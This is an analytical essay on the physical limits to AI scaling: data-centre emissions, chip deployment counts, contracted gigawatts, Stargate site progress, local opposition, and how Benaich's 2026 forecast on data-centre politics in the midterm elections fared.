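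Researchers estimate the emissions of a training run by working out how much electricity it used and multiplying that by the carbon emitted per unit. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as 17,000 cars emit in a year. "Equivalent" means that the figure converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The estimate is more precise than anyone outside xAI could justify, since it depends on assumptions about the hardware, the length of the run and the source of the power. It also excludes emissions from the electricity that Grok 4 has used since then to answer questions.

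### A year of gas power

A single large site can emit far more than that. Suppose a gas plant supplies 1 GW all year, which comes to 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, and emits 0.49 kg of carbon dioxide for each one:

8.76 billion kWh × 0.49 kg ≈ 4.3 million tonnes

The rate of 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour of electricity is an assumption, and the actual rate depends heavily on the generator. Burning gas releases roughly 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a plant that emits 0.49 kg converts about 37% of the heat into electricity. A modern plant that reuses its exhaust heat might convert 55%, which would cut the rate to 0.33 kg and the annual total to 2.9 million tonnes. Small mobile generators tend to be less efficient. These figures exclude methane leaks from wells and pipelines, which would increase the warming effect.

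The plant would emit 4.3 million tonnes a year, matching the estimate for training Grok 4 in just over six days. Its annual emissions are a better guide to the climate problem than those of any one model, because data centres keep running after a training run ends. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, likewise says that training runs make up a small share of overall energy use, though it expects their impact to grow if computing keeps scaling.

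Better Data Center Project projects from Anthropic's computing commitments that the company could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028, about as much as 7.5 GW of gas power would emit over a year at the rate above. The projection would be too high if some of the planned sites opened late or ran below capacity. It includes power from the grid as well as on-site plants. Counting only on-site plants would miss much of the effect, because developers are building another 200 GW of fossil-fuel plants for the grid, in large part to serve data centres.

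The IEA's range for on-site gas is 15 to 27 GW. If that capacity ran all year and emitted 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour, the national total would be roughly 64 to 116 million tonnes. The true figure would be lower if the range includes spare generators, which sit idle most of the time.

### Whether emissions limit scaling

In 2024 Benaich and Chalmers called the environmental and physical problems "closely connected", but they used the word "blocker" only for the physical ones. Emissions threatened the companies' pledges, but nothing on the slides suggested that a company would build less to keep one. If a company misses its target and builds the data centre anyway, its emissions do not limit scaling, and most of the harm falls on other people.

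Developers' choices since then mostly fit that reading. Rabobank finds that the market for on-site power is "selecting for speed, not fuel". Better Data Center Project estimates that renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy from current proposals for dedicated power by 2032. Hyperscalers still buy a great deal of wind and solar power, so their pledges have some influence on what they sign, but the pledges have not stopped the industry from ordering gas turbines.

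Benaich doesn't mention emissions in his 2026 launch essay. Emissions could still slow a project if people living near a gas plant oppose it because of its exhaust, or if the plant needs air-quality permits of the kind that xAI's mobile generators apparently avoided. A carbon tax or a legal cap could make emissions a wider limit. A voluntary pledge for 2030 is a much weaker constraint because the company that made it can abandon it.

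## From announced to operating capacity

Chips go through the same stages as gas plants and reactors. In the Compute Index, the dataset that accompanies his annual report, Benaich sorts Nvidia's AI chips into announced, installing and deployed. Air Street Press published his count for 1 July 2026 of Grace-Blackwell, a design that combines Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips with its Grace processors. Companies had deployed 100,128 of these chips, were installing 308,640 and had announced another 1.66 million:

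100,128 ÷ (100,128 + 308,640 + 1,660,000) ≈ 4.8%

Just under 5% were running. Benaich comments that "a GPU order is not a cluster" (a GPU is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). The buyer still needs a building, electricity, cooling and a network before the chips can be used.

### What the chip count leaves out

The 5% was probably too low even in July. Benaich then listed Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, as installing roughly 110,000 chips. But the June prospectus from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had already reported 220,000 chips online there, as Benaich notes in State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*. Counting those chips as deployed would raise the July share to about 15%.

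Benaich's count may also understate how many chips are operating at Stargate Abilene. Four of the site's eight buildings were already operating in April, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which makes 200,000 running chips at 50,000 per building. Benaich still counted at least 131,000 chips there as installing in October, because Oracle, which owns them, had reported only their delivery. This rule is sensible for a dataset built on public statements, but it can count working chips as still being installed.

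By the cutoff of 1 October, the entries that Benaich marks as deployed add up to about 590,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of the 2.8 million listed. Colossus 2 accounts for 550,000 of them, and that number comes from a post by Musk. Benaich had counted Mistral's 13,800 chips in France as live in July, but he moved them back to installing because he could find no confirmation that they were operating. The jump from 5% to a fifth is therefore weak evidence of how fast the rest of the industry is switching chips on.

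The dataset also covers only a small part of the world's AI computing. The chip counts exclude Google's and Amazon's own designs, and Benaich does not estimate the size of cloud fleets whose owners keep the numbers private. In July he counted about 581,000 deployed chips across Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to 20 million H100s (a Hopper model) by the end of 2025. Even if each chip in Benaich's count were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, Epoch AI's rate for Abilene, they would make up about 7% of that total. Epoch AI estimates that its own data-centre tracker covers 44% of global AI computing.

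Even if the count were complete, a low deployed share would not show a power shortage, because fast growth alone produces a low share. Suppose every chip starts running on schedule two years after it is announced, and the total announced doubles each year. The total is then four times what it was two years earlier, so only 25% of the chips are running. With a three-year wait, the share is 12.5%. Benaich doesn't record why a chip isn't running. It may lack a grid connection or a building, or Nvidia may not have made it yet.

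### Gigawatts under contract

Benaich also adds up the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy or rent, counting only deals whose size the companies have disclosed in gigawatts. The totals below are sums of figures in State of AI Report's *Compute Index* as of 1 October 2026.

| Supplier or chip maker | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW | |
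| Broadcom | 10 GW | |
| Google and Broadcom | | 5 GW |
| AMD | 6 GW | Up to 2 GW |
| Amazon | About 2 GW | Up to 5 GW |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | |
| Microsoft, with Nvidia chips | | Up to 1 GW |
| SpaceX, with Nvidia chips | | More than 0.3 GW |
| Total | About 28.75 GW | About 13.3 GW |

OpenAI's total is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the combined capacity of all AI data centres worldwide at the end of 2025. But Benaich warns that most of the figures are "up to" maximums rather than firm minimums. "Contracted" also overstates how firm some of the deals are, since OpenAI's Nvidia deal is a letter of intent and its Broadcom deal began as a term sheet.

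In July the totals were 26 GW and 6 GW. Anthropic's total more than doubled in three months. AMD signed its deal on 22 July, but the SpaceX lease dates from May, so part of the increase comes from more complete counting rather than new deals.

A deal for chips and a deal for buildings can cover the same capacity, because the buildings house the chips. Benaich leaves out an Ohio campus with 8 GW of IT power because no source shows whether it is part of OpenAI's Nvidia commitment or additional to it. This is probably the site that Deutscher (2026) describes in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, and the 10 GW probably includes cooling and losses.

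### Stargate, site by site

Stargate was announced as a $500 billion, 10 GW project. In April 2026, Epoch AI found seven American sites under development, with 0.6 GW operating and just over 9 GW planned.

| Site | Running, April 2026 | Planned | Power source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 2.0 GW | On-site gas |
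| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 0 | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 0 | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0 | 1.3 GW | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 0 | 1.4 GW | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0 | Under 0.3 GW | Grid |

These figures are for facility power. The developer at Shackelford reports 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW for the whole site. If the original 10 GW was also IT power, the seven sites would fall well short of it.

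Running capacity was about 6% of the plan, much like the July chip count, but most of the rest wasn't late. Construction at five of the six unfinished sites had begun within the previous year, and Epoch AI expected those five to be complete at the end of 2028. The use of on-site gas is better evidence for Benaich's view, since Epoch AI attributes it to long queues for grid connections and expects it to make the sites more expensive.

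By September, Oracle had handed over six of Abilene's eight buildings, which would be 0.9 GW if all six were running at full power. OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjoining 900 MW instead. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still showed the New Mexico site under construction in September, with completion projected for the end of 2028.

Epoch AI also expected financing and equipment to be difficult at this scale. Oracle announced on 20 November that it had secured all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

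The Shackelford campus lacked a permit for enough gas power. Its first permit allowed 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs, and Texas then stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months. *Texas Clears the Way...* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state allowed 2,582 MW on 19 November. Construction had continued in the meantime, so the pause may not have set OpenAI back much.

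### Projects that opponents block or delay

The 2025 deck cites $64 billion of American data-centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, calculated this total by adding up the announced value of each project. Developers had not yet spent most of this money, so the total doesn't measure their losses. About $46 billion was for delayed projects, which may still go ahead. The other $18 billion was for blocked projects, whose developers can try again in another county.

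The $64 billion figure also does not show how much power was involved. At Benaich's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, it would buy 1.3 GW. But a developer who expects the tenant to supply the chips may announce only the cost of the building and its other equipment. Without the $35 billion that Diamandis attributes to chips, a gigawatt costs $15 billion, and $64 billion would buy 4.3 GW.

Data Center Watch later counted another $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects between late March and June 2025. Opposition first raised in planning meetings has also led to laws. Lordstown, for example, has banned future data centres, although it already has a Stargate site.

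A data centre project that has been blocked can still move forward. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7 to 0 against Project Blue, a large data centre linked to Amazon, after weeks of public pressure over water. The site lay outside the city limits, so the council could refuse to annex it but could not forbid construction on county land. The project then advanced through county channels and won a state utility approval, according to the website of Benaich's State of AI Report, which concludes that "the politics can be loud and the build can still happen." A count of blocked projects made the day after the vote would have included Project Blue.

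A refusal can still delay a developer or force a change of design or water supply, and a developer with no other authority to turn to would have to leave. Local consent therefore constrains individual sites, but adding up the refusals overstates how much capacity the country loses.

### The election forecast

In October 2025 Benaich forecast that "Datacenter NIMBYism takes the US by storm" and sways certain midterm or gubernatorial elections in 2026. (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard".) Some early evidence came in November 2025, when Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia on a platform that included making data centres pay their fair share for power, and two Democrats unseated Georgia utility regulators with more than 62% of the vote.

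His website then set out that the prediction would count as a hit if there was evidence that an AI infrastructure project had "materially shaped" a 2026 race. That evidence could come from a candidate's platform, an advertisement, a debate, a poll or an analysis of the results. This test is looser than it looks, because an advertisement shows only that a campaign thought the issue would move voters.

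The report graded the forecast "partial" on 8 October 2026, almost four weeks before the vote. Critics of data centres had won primaries by then, but their effect on the November results "remained unresolved at publication", according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

The first half of the forecast has clearly come true. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) reports that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of the 47 local measures he tracked on 3 November, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia, an election encyclopaedia, counted 40 wins for restrictions in 41 measures. Support for restrictions averaged 79% in votes on a specific project, but only 51% in votes on procedural rules that never mentioned data centres.

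Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), and 32 of 34 winning governors support tighter rules. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley came to support a moratorium under pressure from his Republican opponent. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after calling for a moratorium.

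It is much harder to establish whether any of this changed who won. Lundry compares several polls, and the results vary with the question asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a survey by TrueDot, which OpenAI paid for, just 3% named data centres as their most important issue. TrueDot also split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote; 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but the 24-point gap is a good reason to distrust the NBC figure too, since people tend to say that whatever a pollster asks about had some influence on them.

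CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) says the evidence suggests that the issue "probably didn't actually flip many votes". In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers at least partly disagree, arguing that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. Their survey dates from August, so it can show that opposition was widespread but not how it affected votes in November.

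The most direct test uses election returns. Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, compared 1,540 counties in 16 states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Counties with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further towards the Democrats than other counties in the same states. In strongly Republican counties with projects that were only proposed, the gap was 1.1 points after the group adjusted for population, race, past voting and similar factors. Republican vote totals fell more in strongly Republican host counties than in comparable ones, while Democratic totals did not change significantly, which suggests that some Republicans did not vote.

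Humans First itself calls this an association, not proof. Developers don't choose counties at random, and places that attract data centres may have been changing politically for other reasons. The effect is also small compared with some winning margins. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after attacking the incumbent, Jon Husted, as "the face of data centers in Ohio". A shift of 2.2 points in every county would not have reversed that result. But comparing counties misses any statewide effect of such advertisements, so the real effect could be larger.

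The forecast now looks correct by the criteria on Benaich's website, which the advertisements and platforms alone come close to meeting. The forecast as worded is still unproven, because nobody has shown that data centres decided a particular race.

The vote has not yet stopped much construction either. Thomas reports that Texas approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres in one week of November, when Hinojosa had not yet taken office.

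The State of AI Report lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among Benaich's 69 graded forecasts since 2018. That is 48% on full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials. Upgrading this forecast from a partial to a hit would add only about one point to either figure. The ten forecasts from 2025 did worse than average, with two hits, five partials and three misses.

Benaich and his co-authors graded all of these forecasts themselves, and the website carries advice to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". That advice is fair, because they gave a partial to a 2023 forecast that regulators would investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 American election, with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time." A hit rate near one half isn't poor in itself, because many of the forecasts were for unusual events. But it is almost no guide to his judgement on electricity,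 since only one of the 69, the data-centre forecast, bears on it even indirectly.
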